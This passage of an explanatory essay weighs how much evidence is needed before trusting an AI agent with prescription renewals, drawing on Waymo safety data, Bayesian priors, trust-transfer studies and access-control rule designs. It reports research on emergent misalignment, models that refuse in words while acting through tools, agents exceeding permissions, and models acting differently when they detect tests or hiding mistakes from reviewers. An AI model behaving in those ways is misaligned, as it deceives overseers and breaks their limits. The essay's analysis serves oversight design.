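| Failure rate 20 percent below the human rate, with an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference | 11 billion miles | 161 million miles | 65 million miles |

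A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover 11 billion. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not establish a car's safety before its release. They also mention that the car industry sometimes accepts 50 percent confidence for components. That standard would cut the number of cases the clinic needs from 240,000 to about 55,000, but an agent whose risk is exactly at the threshold would pass half the time.

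Ten years later, the robotaxi company Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. Its cars had 0.01 crashes causing serious injury or death per million miles, 95 percent fewer than the 0.21 for human drivers in the same areas. Over the full distance, its cars had about 3 such crashes, and human drivers would have had about 58. This difference is far too large to be due to chance. Crashes causing any injury fell by 82 percent.

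Researchers outside the company have also found large reductions in crashes. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, studied about 50 million of Waymo's driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 68 percent fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to the police, and 81 percent fewer injury crashes. The researchers could not calculate rates for other companies because those companies don't publish their mileage.

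So driverless cars have met a demanding threshold for injuries. They have not yet done so for deaths, even though Waymo's mileage is now very close to 275 million. That figure assumes no deaths over those miles, and it uses a national death rate that includes motorways and motorcycles. Waymo says it has not driven far enough for a statistically meaningful comparison of fatal crashes alone, so it does not report them separately. Waymo (2026) reports that its cars now drive more than 4 million miles a week. At that pace, another 275 million miles would take about 16 months, and reaching 11 billion would take roughly 50 years.

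Small local samples have the same problem. Human drivers would have had about 1.2 serious or fatal crashes over the distance Waymo had covered in Atlanta, and its cars had none. But a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have a 30 percent chance of that result. The record is also limited to certain driving conditions. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) caution that the cars travel only on urban roads Waymo has already mapped, and Waymo notes that its cities get little snow.

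Waymo collected most of this evidence after it removed the driver. It opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, when it had too little mileage for anyone to show that the cars would cause fewer serious injuries. A rule that required today's record in advance would have delayed the service that produced it, perhaps by decades. The clinic doesn't face quite the same dilemma, because its agent can draft 240,000 renewals while a clinician approves each one, and the clinician has time to think, unlike a backup driver who must react in a second.

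### Getting by with fewer cases

Engineers can reduce the amount of testing needed in several ways. The simplest is to count less severe events, which happen more often. Bishop (2016) proposed counting crashes instead of deaths in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?*, his contribution to a mailing-list discussion of the RAND report. He argued that seat belts and airbags stop many crashes from becoming fatal, and that driverless cars will still have them. About a million miles would then be enough. Thomas (2016) replied that this holds only if the cars meet the same range of conditions as human drivers, and equally often.

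The clinic could do the same with wrong doses that a pharmacist catches before the patient takes them. If 1 wrong dose in 100 causes harm, a harm threshold of 1.25 in 100,000 corresponds to 1.25 wrong doses in 1,000. Establishing that takes only 2,400 renewals without a wrong dose. But this assumes that the agent's wrong doses cause harm as often as a clinician's. An agent might make fewer but stranger mistakes, and if 1 in 20 of its wrong doses caused harm, it could pass the test with five times the permitted harm rate. Waymo's data show that such ratios do differ between human and AI drivers. About 1 in 18 of human drivers' injury crashes was serious or fatal, compared with about 1 in 60 of Waymo's. Counting injuries would therefore have understated Waymo's advantage, but in other cases the difference could favour humans.

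Simulation can concentrate on dangerous cases that are rare in ordinary use. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of each driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated it, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. This is good evidence about how the software handles situations in which people die. It can't show how often the software creates dangerous situations that no human driver would, because the reconstructed crashes don't include any. Testing an AI system on a clinic's worst past prescribing errors would be useful but limited in the same way.

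Another approach also counts evidence from before deployment, since mileage is never the only evidence of a car's safety when it goes on the road. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 post to a mailing list for safety engineers, describes work by its author and colleagues that revisits the RAND calculation on this basis. They asked how much safe driving adds to the confidence that earlier precautions have already justified.

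A conservative version of this Bayesian method takes one modest claim from the evaluators and assumes the worst about everything else. Suppose that, before any live use, the clinic's evaluators are 90 percent confident that the agent harms no more than one patient per million renewals. The worst case consistent with that claim is a 90 percent chance that the rate is exactly one in a million and a 10 percent chance that it is just above the threshold. After *n* clean renewals, the odds that the agent meets the threshold are 9 to 1 multiplied by the chance of a clean run at the lower rate divided by the chance at the higher rate. The odds reach 19 to 1, or 95 percent confidence, after about 65,000 renewals. With only 50 percent confidence at the start, the evaluators would need about 256,000, and the method would not reduce the number of renewals required.

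The clinic's result therefore depends on whether the 90 percent was justified. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* acknowledges that strong claims remain hard to prove and that the final confidence depends heavily on the initial confidence. A developer's good reputation justifies little of that initial confidence. Littlewood and Strigini show that if a development method has succeeded *n* times out of *n*, and an observer knows nothing else, the chance that it succeeds again is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes out of ten, the next product still has a 1 in 12 chance of falling short.

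Clinics can also reduce the loss from each error. Suppose the dispensing software refuses any dose above a fixed maximum for each drug, and this cuts the average loss from a harmful error to $10,000. The threshold then rises to 1.25 in 1,000, and 2,400 clean renewals are enough to meet it. A fixed maximum is also simple enough to check directly, without waiting for rare failures. In *Design for Validation*, Johnson and Butler similarly recommend designing life-critical systems so that their reliability doesn't depend on quantities engineers can't measure accurately.

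Multiplying the failure rates of several safeguards gives the right combined rate only if the safeguards fail independently. Suppose the agent makes 1 harmful error in 1,000 and a checking program misses 1 error in 100. Together they would let through 1 in 100,000 if the checker were as good on the cases the agent gets wrong as on any others. But some cases are hard for both. If the checker misses a fifth of the agent's actual errors, 1 in 5,000 gets through, twenty times as many. Experiments with separately written programs have found this pattern. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, in *Modelling software design diversity*, see clear evidence that using several versions improves reliability somewhat, but Littlewood and Strigini warned in an earlier paper that the gain is much smaller than it would be if failures were independent. A dose limit that uses no language model is less likely than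 a second agent to fail on the same cases as the first.

### When the model changes

Every count so far applies only if the agent stays the same. If its developer replaces the language model after 200,000 clean renewals, those renewals are evidence about a system the clinic no longer uses. The new version may be better on average and still fail on requests that the old one handled correctly. Littlewood and Strigini made this point about ordinary bug fixes, warning that the harm a bad fix can do to reliability has no upper limit. They saw no way to gain high confidence in a fix except to run the software for a long time afterwards without a failure.

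Frequent updates can therefore make a threshold impossible to meet. A clinic with 200 renewals a day that receives a new model every three months collects at most about 18,000 cases per version. Even if all are clean, the upper bound is 1.7 in 10,000, about 13 times the threshold. A thousand such clinics that pooled their results could collect 240,000 cases in less than two days, but a wrong dose may take weeks to cause visible harm.

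Starting again from zero is too strict if a change is small and testers can show what it affects. Waymo combines the miles from all its software releases, because dividing them would leave too few for each comparison, and it evaluates every new release separately before using it. The combined figure is good evidence about the company's service as a whole, but weaker evidence about the current release. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* reports that later work has extended the Bayesian approach to changes in a car or its use, which would let an evaluator carry over part of an old record. Carrying over part of a language model's record requires some reason to think the new version behaves like the old one on the cases that matter. Evaluators could get some evidence of this by running both versions on the same requests and having clinicians examine every difference, although they would miss errors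 that both versions make.

The clinic can also keep its count by refusing updates, but it then keeps the old model's faults, including any the developer has already fixed. Even without updates, the record becomes less relevant as new drugs come into use.

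## What a record in one domain shows about another

The clinic could shorten its test if it counted some of the agent's refund record towards the 240,000 renewals. That would be trust transfer, and it makes sense only if performance on refunds helps predict performance on prescriptions.

### General and situational trust

The computer scientist Stephen Marsh gave a formal account of this problem in 1994, and restates it in *And so, to Calculations*, a chapter of his later textbook. *General trust* is how far one party trusts another overall, while *situational trust* is how far it trusts the other with a particular task. Marsh trusts his brother in general, for example, but not to fly a plane. His formula is

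situational trust = utility × importance × general trust

where utility is what the truster stands to gain and importance is how much the truster wants the task done. The truster goes ahead if the result exceeds a *cooperation threshold*:

cooperation threshold = (perceived risk ÷ perceived competence) × importance

The bar therefore rises with the risk and falls with the other party's competence at the task.

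Suppose the office agent has earned a general trust of 0.8 by handling refunds, where 1 is blind faith. The clinic rates both the utility and the importance of renewals at 0.9, so situational trust is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8, or about 0.65. If the clinic rates the risk at 0.5 and the agent's competence with prescriptions at 0.6, the threshold is 0.5/0.6 × 0.9 = 0.75. Situational trust is below that, so a clinician keeps approving renewals. For refunds, with a risk of 0.1 and a competence of 0.95, the threshold would be about 0.09.

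Competence is the hardest of these numbers to supply, because the agent has never renewed a prescription. For a familiar agent in an unfamiliar situation, Marsh's 1994 version multiplies the agent's average competence in other situations by general trust, which gives 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76 for renewals. The threshold falls to 0.59, and the agent now qualifies. There is no new evidence about how it handles prescriptions; the clinic has only changed its assumption about how much the agent's record on refunds shows about renewals.

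### Counting old cases at a discount

Medical statisticians have a more exact way to state such an assumption. When they test a new drug, they often have results from earlier trials in which similar patients took a placebo, and they want to use those results without treating them as equal to new ones. *A Study on the Power Parameter in Power Prior Bayesian Analysis* (2022) explains one method, the *power prior*, which gives the old data a weight *w* between 0 and 1.

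Let *q* be the chance that an agent handles a case correctly. The probability of a record with *s* successes and *f* failures is proportional to *q*ˢ(1 − *q*)ᶠ. The power prior raises this to the power *w*, which gives *q*ʷˢ(1 − *q*)ʷᶠ, the same as for a record with *ws* successes and *wf* failures. An observer who began by treating every value of *q* as equally likely would then have a Beta(1 + *ws*, 1 + *wf*) distribution for *q*. The clinic would start from this distribution and update it with each renewal.

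If an agent has 100,000 clean cases elsewhere, a weight of *w* = 0.01 gives Beta(1,001, 1) and counts those cases as 1,000 clean renewals, while *w* = 0 gives Beta(1, 1) and ignores them. At 200 renewals a day, a weight of 0.01 would shorten the clinic's test by five days, and a weight of 0.5 by more than eight months.

A fixed weight gives strange results when the old record is very large. At *w* = 0.01, 24 million clean refunds would count as 240,000 clean renewals, and the agent would meet the prescription threshold without having processed any prescriptions.

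The office agent's real record is worse, since employees corrected 200 of its 40,000 refunds. However much weight the clinic gives it, an error rate of 1 in 200 can't help show that the rate of harmful prescribing errors is below 1.25 in 100,000. Before using the record, the clinic would have to decide which refund mistakes resemble a harmful prescribing error. A typo in the covering email probably doesn't, but sending one customer's money to another might.

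Refund data alone cannot determine the right value of *w*, however much there is, because *w* describes how two error rates are related and refund data measure only one of them. Statisticians can treat *w* as unknown and estimate it together with the error rate. *Posterior Quantification of Borrowing from Multiple Historical Control Data* (2026) describes versions of this approach with a separate weight for each old source. But these estimates rely on data from the new setting, and until some arrive, the estimate of *w* is whatever the statistician assumed at the start.

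When errors are rare, it takes a lot of new data to find out whether an agent's record in one domain carries over to another. An agent that harms 1 patient in 100,000 has a 99 percent chance of getting through its first 1,000 prescription renewals without harming anyone, and an agent that harms 1 in 10,000 has a 90 percent chance. A clinic would need tens of thousands of renewals to tell them apart, and by then it would have collected much of the evidence it had hoped to get from the agent's record elsewhere.

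### Dropping the old record when it conflicts

A *robust prior* allows for the possibility that the old record is misleading. It is a weighted mix of a belief based on the old data and a vague belief that ignores them. *Including historical control data in simultaneous inference for pre-clinical multi-arm studies* (2026) interprets a weight of 0.2 on the vague part as allowing a 20 percent chance that the old and new data conflict. As new results arrive, the weight shifts towards whichever part predicted them better.

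*On fixed and uncertain mixture prior weights* (2023) works through an example based on a drug trial that borrowed data on 179 placebo patients from eight earlier trials. The old data, with a weight of 0.75, suggested that about a quarter of placebo patients would improve. Suppose that four of the first six new ones did. The old data gave this result a probability of 0.043, and the vague belief gave it 0.143. The new weight on the old data is

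(0.75 × 0.043) / (0.75 × 0.043 + 0.25 × 0.143) ≈ 0.475

so six patients are enough to remove more than a third of the old record's influence.

The method is less safe when errors are rare. Suppose the clinic gives 75 percent weight to a belief that counts the 100,000 clean cases in full, and 25 percent to one that treats every error rate as equally likely. Two harmful errors in the first 500 renewals would cut the old record's weight to about 4 percent, which seems right. But 500 renewals without a harmful error would raise that weight to 99.9 percent, so after two and a half days the clinic would credit the agent with nearly all 100,000 old cases.

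This happens because the vague belief treats an error rate of 50 percent as no less likely than a tiny one, so any competent performance favors the old record. If the alternative belief were instead that the agent harms 1 patient in 1,000, which is still 80 times the threshold, the same 500 renewals would raise the weight only to 83 percent. The clinic therefore has to consider what kind of failure it is worried about before it borrows anything. Some of the later methods that *WOW* (2025) discusses similarly require the user to specify how large a difference between old and new data would matter.

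### How far reliability carries

If experiments showed that AI systems are about equally reliable at different tasks, the clinic could justify a high weight. But one record fits many descriptions. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) applies a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who pointed out that the same observations can support incompatible predictions. The refund record fits both "this agent handles routine requests well" and "this agent handles refunds well". These descriptions differ only in what they imply about cases nobody has observed yet, and another 40,000 refunds would not help to choose between them.

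A model's results can differ even between very similar tasks. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 136 families of questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture without steam rising from them. Each family contained four versions of one task, with details such as names or layout changed, and each model answered every version six times. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, answered correctly 97.8 percent of the time. Its estimated chance of answering all four versions correctly four times each was 92.4 percent. For Claude Opus 5.5, the figures were 91.2 and 63.0 percent. The researchers kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong, so these rates probably exaggerate how often the models fail at easy tasks in general.

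Among the 12 most reliable models, failing one version was only a weak sign that a model would fail others in the same family. The correlation within families was between 0.09 and 0.20, where 0 means that a model's results on the versions are unrelated and 1 means that it succeeds or fails on all of them together. In most families where one of these models made a mistake, its mistakes were all on one version.

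Larger changes of task can produce much larger differences in performance. In *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), Claude Fable 5, which had done very well on reasoning and coding tests, solved 3.5 percent of a set of visual tasks. The best model solved 10.6 percent, and people averaged 96.1 percent. It is also hard for people to guess where the gaps are. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) cites a field experiment with management consultants, in which AI improved their performance on some realistic tasks and worsened it on others that looked similar.

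*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on the same tasks under different conditions. The tasks were simulated customer service, which included issuing refunds, and general research that required web browsing and several steps of reasoning. Most models coped well when tools failed or data arrived in a different format, but many did worse when the researchers reworded the instructions without changing their meaning. Across two years of model releases, reliability improved moderately in customer service but hardly at all on the research tasks.

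A model's record as a chatbot is also weak evidence of how it will behave as an agent with tools. When Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, pressed six models to take forbidden actions in regulated domains, all six sometimes refused in words while using a tool to do what they had refused. Their behavior also depended on whether their standing instructions stressed caution, encouraged tool use or did neither. Across these three sets of instructions, the share of cases in which a model avoided forbidden actions varied by 21 percentage points for the least affected model and by 57 for the most affected. The office agent would get new instructions at the clinic as well as new tools.

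Monitoring tools may have the same limits as the agents they watch. In *Divergent Paths* (2026), researchers trained a program to tell successful agent runs from failed ones. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored as high as 0.835 on runs by models not seen in training, close to its 0.86 on familiar models. But it did no better than an untrained version on unfamiliar sets of tasks. A clinic that bought a program to flag the agent's doubtful refunds would have little reason to expect it to flag doubtful renewals.

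Some qualities do carry over between domains. In *Pressure Reveals Character*, Petrova and Burden (2026) tested 24 models on 904 scenarios covering 37 kinds of behaviour, including honesty and willingness to accept correction. Models that did well on one kind tended to do well on most others, and a single general factor accounted for a substantial part of the variation. A better record elsewhere is therefore a good reason to choose one model over another. It is much weaker evidence of how often the chosen model will fail. The highest-scoring model still failed a tenth of the scenarios, and the clinic needs to know whether the agent's rate of harm is below 1.25 in 100,000.

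Training in good behaviour can also spread to other tasks, but only in part. In *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026), researchers trained one version of a model to complete its tasks and another to stay within its permissions as well. The safety-trained version broke the rules in none of its 48 attempts at one kind of task. On a different kind, it broke them in 27.4 percent of 62 runs, compared with 45.2 percent for the other version. Anyone who had seen only the 48 clean attempts would have expected far fewer violations on the second kind of task.

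### Emergent misalignment

Training a model to behave badly in one domain can make it behave badly in others. Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on thousands of coding requests paired with insecure code. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as suggesting violence as a way to make money quickly, an effect known as *emergent misalignment*. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), the model gave misaligned answers 20 percent of the time on eight selected questions and 6 percent of the time on a broader set of 48.

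The effect largely disappeared when the researchers presented the same insecure code as material for a security course. The model seems to have learned less from the faulty code than from the kind of assistant that would secretly give it to a user. Later experiments support this interpretation. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* identifies a pattern of internal activity present in the model before the harmful training. Suppressing that pattern during training cut the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7 percent to zero.

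Training on bad medical or financial advice has similar effects. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), researchers trained GPT-4o on wrong advice about health, law, personal finance and several other subjects. Wrong advice in each subject produced a similar degree of broad misalignment, and subtly wrong advice produced slightly more than obviously wrong advice. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7 percent.

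Models differ greatly in how much harmful training on one subject changes their behaviour on others. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, trained eight models on 13 harmful datasets and left out test questions on the same subject as the training. They scored the change in behaviour from 0, for no change, to 1, for the worst possible result. The average was 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, although their training method may have had less effect on Qwen's unusual design. Harmless training on the same prompts caused almost no change, so the content of the answers caused the effect.

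Misalignment also spreads unevenly. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), a model trained on wrong career advice gave misaligned answers most often to questions about safety and harm, which were closest to its training. Mixing in ordinary data can weaken the effect. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), half of the training data was ordinary conversation, and only one of six models became significantly misaligned, at a rate of 18 percent.

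For the clinic's decision, these experiments are relevant mainly to how the agent was trained. If the office company retrained its agent on a batch of fraudulent refunds, the clinic would have good reason to worry about how the agent handles prescriptions, even though the retraining did not involve them. But a few mistakes that a finished agent makes in use do not retrain it.

### Whether failures should count for more

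Emergent misalignment seems to support a cautious rule that counts an AI system's failures in one domain against it in a new one, but doesn't count its successes in its favour. People often treat each other this way. *Computational Foundations for Strategic Coopetition* (2025) cites behavioural research showing that trust builds slowly and erodes quickly. But this research describes a human habit, which may or may not suit AI agents.

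For ordinary slips, the evidence goes against the rule. The models that Kelly and colleagues tested often failed one version of a question and answered the others correctly every time. A slip on one task is therefore weak evidence of how a model will do on a slightly different one, let alone in a different domain. Good behaviour can also spread, as it did in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*.

The rule also inflates the expected error rate. Suppose the clinic counted each corrected refund as 1 and each successful one as 0.01. The 39,800 successes would count as 398 and the 200 failures as 200, which gives Beta(399, 201). The clinic would start out expecting the agent to get about a third of its renewals wrong, even though its error rate on refunds was 1 in 200. A clinic may choose to be that cautious, but the result isn't an estimate of the agent's actual error rate.

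It makes more sense to sort failures by their likely cause. If the log shows that the agent read $15 as $50 on a blurred receipt, the clinic should hardly care unless it receives scanned documents. But if the log shows that the agent noticed its mistake and hid it from the employee reviewing its work, the clinic should care a great deal, because the agent could do the same to a clinician. "Emergent Misalignment" gives this distinction some support, since training on insecure code made models broadly misaligned when the code seemed deceptive, but mostly didn't when the code seemed meant for teaching. Even then, the clinic should compare the number of mistakes the agent concealed with the number it could have concealed.

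### Reputations built on small stakes

The refund example has so far assumed that the agent's record is a fair sample of how it handles refunds. A record can also mislead because someone had a reason to make it look good. For example, a seller in an online marketplace can collect thousands of good ratings by selling phone cases, then take payment for an expensive watch and never send it.

If cheating once would destroy a seller's reputation, a seller who cares only about money will cheat whenever the gain is greater than the future profit that depends on that reputation. Suppose the seller makes $2 on each phone case, sells 500 a year and expects to trade for two more years. The reputation is worth at most $2,000. Risking that to keep a customer's $10 without sending the phone case would be foolish. But taking $5,000 for a watch and never sending it would leave the seller $3,000 better off,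 even after losing the whole business. If the fraud had only a 50 percent chance of being discovered, the reputation would protect buyers only up to $1,000.

More good ratings for a seller's phone cases wouldn't reassure someone buying a watch, because a patient cheat also behaves honestly when the stakes are low. *Intelligent AI Delegation* proposes replacing a single reputation score with a set of signed credentials, each for a particular skill or domain, which would at least show the buyer what the ratings were for.

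*Intelligent AI Delegation* also suggests that a valuable reputation would give AI agents an incentive to act reliably. This is more plausible for the companies that run the agents than for the agents themselves. If a scandal would cost the office company $2 million in future business, it has a reason not to hide a fault that would cost $100,000 to fix, but it might still hide a fault that would cost $5 million. The reputation offers no protection against a criminal who takes control of the agent, because the criminal values it only as a way to reach accounts restricted to trusted agents.

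One remedy is to raise the stakes gradually. The economist Joel Watson analysed this in papers on "starting small" (1999 and 2002). In his model, each of two partners suspects that the other might betray them for a quick gain. He showed that two trustworthy partners can still build up to full cooperation, however pessimistic they are at first, if the early stakes are small enough and rise slowly enough. An untrustworthy partner must choose between a small gain now and a larger one later, and some reveal themselves by taking the small gain, while little is at stake. *Quantifying and qualifying trust* (2010) similarly describes building trust in steps, so that the loss from an attack at any point would stay below a set limit.

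Starting small doesn't make the final step safe if the partner would gain more by cheating there than it would lose in total. It also fails if the stakes jump, as they would if the wealth adviser went from $50 refunds straight to a $500,000 transfer. The adviser could instead handle transfers of $100, then $1,000, then $10,000. These small transfers would also provide evidence about honest mistakes, because they are the same kind of work as the large ones. The clinic could similarly begin with drugs for which a wrong dose is unlikely to do serious harm, although that would provide less evidence about drugs that are harder to prescribe.

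### When a model recognises a test

A model can also behave well under observation and worse afterwards even if it has no reputation to protect. In 2025 and 2026, AI developers and outside researchers found that advanced models sometimes recognise that they are being tested and act differently as a result, often by following the rules more closely. Domingues and colleagues mention a related problem, in which attempts to remove emergent misalignment left models that passed standard tests but misbehaved when a prompt contained certain cues.

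This weakens evidence about choices, such as whether an agent admits uncertainty, stays within its permissions or takes a forbidden shortcut. An agent that always refers doubtful renewals to a clinician during a test might do so less often afterwards. The same concern applies to live work if the agent can tell that a person will check each draft before it is used. The concern is weaker for refunds that the agent issued to real customers without review, since nothing about them resembled a test.

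Tests can still measure ordinary errors, such as those caused by gaps in knowledge or misread documents, unless the agent works more carefully when it detects a test. An agent that never learned the difference between two drugs with similar names will confuse them whether or not it recognises a test.

The clinic could test whether the agent behaves differently when it sees signs of review, while clinicians still review every renewal. It would hide those signs from the agent in a randomly chosen half of the renewals. If the agent refers fewer doubtful cases to clinicians in that half, its record under open review is too favourable. If the two halves match, the clinic can be more confident about behaviour that occurs often enough to measure, but a violation that happens once in 100,000 renewals would probably not appear in either half.

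## Rules for combining domain limits with earned trust

However much weight the clinic gives the agent's refund record, it needs a rule for combining earned trust with the clinic's own limits. The rule has to be exact enough for software to apply to every request, and a manager applying it by hand should get the same answer.

### Why a weighted average fails

A natural idea is to add up the reasons for trusting the agent, subtract the risk, and grant more freedom as the total rises. Shihab, Felde and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI*, study a score of this type:

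score = 0.5 × trust + 0.3 × stability − 0.2 × risk

Each input runs from 0 to 1. A score below 0.20 gives level 0, and the level rises by one at 0.20, 0.35, 0.50, 0.65 and 0.80.

Suppose the office agent's refund record has earned it 0.95 for both trust and stability. For a refund with a risk of 0.1, it scores 0.74, which is level 4. For a prescription renewal with the maximum risk of 1, it scores 0.56, which is level 3, just one level lower. A newer agent with 0.6 for both trust and stability would score 0.46 on the refund, which is level 2. The formula would give the trusted agent more freedom with prescriptions than the newer agent gets with refunds.

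Shihab and colleagues don't propose using the score this way. Their risk figure describes current conditions, and they attach no permissions to the levels. But any weighted average has this weakness unless risk has enough weight to outweigh everything else. In this formula, a risk weight above 0.6 would hold even a perfect agent to level 0 at maximum risk. It would also restrict the agent in milder cases. With a weight of 0.65, an action with a risk of only 0.3 would drop the office agent from level 4 to level 3. Anyone who later added another reason for trust to the formula could also undo the protection without noticing.

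*Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy*, a design from Amazon Web Services, deals with part of this problem. It scores each agent out of 100, with 20 points for safety. An agent with no safety points and full marks elsewhere would score 80, enough for the "trusted" tier. The design therefore adds a separate safety floor, and an agent that falls below it moves to a lower tier whatever its total score.

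### Rules that keep a limit in place

For the office agent, a scale with four levels is enough. At level 0 it only advises, at level 1 it acts after a person approves, at level 2 it acts and a person reviews later, and at level 3 it acts without review. Four rules can combine these levels with a domain's limits:

- *Minimum rule*: the granted level is the lower of the earned level and the autonomy cap, or min(earned, cap).
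- *Veto*: the action goes ahead only if every condition holds, so a single failed condition blocks it.
- *Strict priority*: someone ranks the rules in advance, and the highest-ranked rule that covers the action decides alone.
- *Raised bar*: only evidence from the domain itself counts towards the earned level, and a higher level requires more of it.

Under the minimum rule, an agent that has earned level 3 in a domain with a cap of 1 gets level 1, and no further success changes that. A raised bar lets the agent advance, but only through work in the domain. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) sets a bar of this kind, requiring more test scenarios and a higher pass mark for each higher autonomy level. The two rules work well together, with the raised bar setting the earned level and the cap limiting it.

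Permissions don't always fit on one scale. One rule might allow transfers of up to $1,000 to any account, and another might allow up to $10,000 to registered accounts only. Neither is lower than the other, but they overlap in transfers of up to $1,000 to registered accounts. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, state the minimum rule in this more general form:

active authority = proposed authority ∩ ceiling

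The symbol ∩ means what the two sets have in common. Evidence can change how much of the authority below the ceiling is active, but only a new grant from the user can change the ceiling. Zhang and Zhang argue that good performance shows an agent is competent but does not show whether it will resist an attacker who plants instructions in an email. The agent may also have produced much of the evidence itself, such as test results and logs, which would give it some control over how much authority it gains.

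*AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) uses a veto. Before each use of a tool, its software checks seven conditions, including trust, and blocks the use if any of them fails. The sample rule for bank payments requires a trust score of at least 0.8, a balance check beforehand, and a recipient whose details come from a trusted source such as the user's instructions. An agent with a perfect score still can't pay an account it knows only from an incoming email. When all the conditions hold, the agent gets permission to make one payment within 30 seconds.

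### XACML and zero trust

Security engineers had to deal with conflicting permissions long before AI agents existed. The standards body OASIS publishes XACML, a language for writing access rules that software can evaluate. The result of applying a rule to a request is Permit, Deny, Not Applicable or, if an error prevented a clear result, Indeterminate. A *combining algorithm* then turns the results from different rules into one decision.

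Suppose the office company has a rule that permits unreviewed action because of the agent's record, and the clinic has a rule that denies any renewal that a clinician hasn't approved. The result depends on the algorithm used to combine the two rules. The middle column shows what happens if the clinic's rule fails, perhaps because the drug database is unreachable.

| Algorithm | Company permits, clinic denies | Company permits, clinic's rule fails | No rule applies |
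|---|---|---|---|
| Deny-overrides | Deny | Indeterminate | Not Applicable |
| Permit-overrides | Permit | Permit | Not Applicable |
| Deny-unless-permit | Permit | Permit | Deny |
| Permit-unless-deny | Deny | Permit | Permit |
| First-applicable | Whichever rule comes first | Permit if the company's rule comes first, otherwise Indeterminate | Not Applicable |

Choosing permit-overrides lets earned trust cancel the clinic's limit, even if the limit is written correctly. Deny-unless-permit can do the same despite its cautious name, because one Permit overrides any number of Denies. But it always gives a definite answer, so a clinic can apply deny-overrides to all the rules and then pass the single result through deny-unless-permit, which turns errors and gaps into refusals.

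First-applicable is a form of strict priority. It works if someone has thought about the order, but a new rule in the wrong place can disable every rule below it without warning.

XACML combines yes-or-no answers. NIST, the US standards agency, also describes systems that use scores in its *zero-trust architecture*, in which software checks each request instead of trusting everything inside the company's network. A criteria-based system grants a request only if every condition holds, so one failed condition blocks it. A score-based system adds up weighted evidence and compares the total with a threshold set for the resource. If the score is too low, the system can refuse the request or grant less access, such as permission to read a file but not change it.

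A separate threshold for each resource is better than one for everything, since the clinic could require a much higher score for prescriptions than for opening hours. But a system with a high enough score would still get access to prescriptions. For the domain limit to override the score, the clinic would have to add a condition that no score can satisfy, such as a clinician's approval.

NIST also distinguishes systems that evaluate each request alone from *contextual* ones, which factor in recent behaviour. If a personnel officer normally opens 20 to 30 employee records a day, a contextual system may send an alert when the number passes 100. An accountant who logs in at midnight from an unfamiliar place may have to meet a stricter standard. NIST prefers contextual systems where they are practical, though it expects early versions to reject some legitimate requests until administrators adjust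 them.

The office agent's refund record is a good way to spot unusual activity. The agent issues 40,000 refunds a year, or about 110 a day, so 1,000 before noon would suggest a fault or an intruder.

### Four requests to the office agent

The office company could combine these rules in a short program:

```
decide(action):
    rules = all domain rules that cover the action
    if there are no rules, or any rule fails to run:
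        return "hold for a person"
    if any rule reserves the action to a person:
        return "advise only"
    if amount + total of last 24 hours > exposure limit:
        return "refuse"
    earned = level earned in this domain
    cap = lowest cap in rules
    return min(earned, cap, agent_ceiling)
```

The last term, `agent_ceiling`, is normally 3. The company can lower it after a failure serious enough to matter in every domain.

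Suppose the agent receives four requests on the same day. It has already moved $12,000 of the adviser's client money, and the bank's exposure limit is $20,000.

| Request | Earned level | Cap | Result | What decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer a question about an order | 3 | 3 | No review | Earned level |
| Refund $40 | 3 | 2 | Later review | Autonomy cap |
| Move $15,000 of client money | 1 | 2 | Refused | Exposure limit |
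| Renew a prescription | 1 | 2 | Prior review | Raised bar |

The company caps refunds at level 2 because it always wants to check a sample. The transfer would bring the day's total to $27,000, so the program blocks it regardless of the agent's level. A $5,000 transfer would have been within the limit, but a person would still have had to approve it because the agent has no track record with transfers.

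The agent has no record of renewals either. In this version of the clinic's rules, 240,000 clean renewals could take it to level 2. If the clinic set the cap at level 1 instead, a clinician would approve every renewal, no matter how many the agent got right.

### Payments in pieces

Many companies require approval only above a certain amount. Goujon (2026), in *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems*, plans approval thresholds by risk level and amount but leaves the figures to future work. The earlier break-even formula can supply an amount: if a mistaken transfer loses the whole sum, review pays for itself on transfers larger than *c*/(*pd*). With a $10 review, reviewers who catch 80 percent of errors, and an error rate of 1 in 1,000, the threshold is $12,500. If the error rate falls to 1 in 10,000, the threshold rises to $125,000. Because the threshold rises as the agent's record improves,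 there is reason to keep a fixed exposure limit as well.

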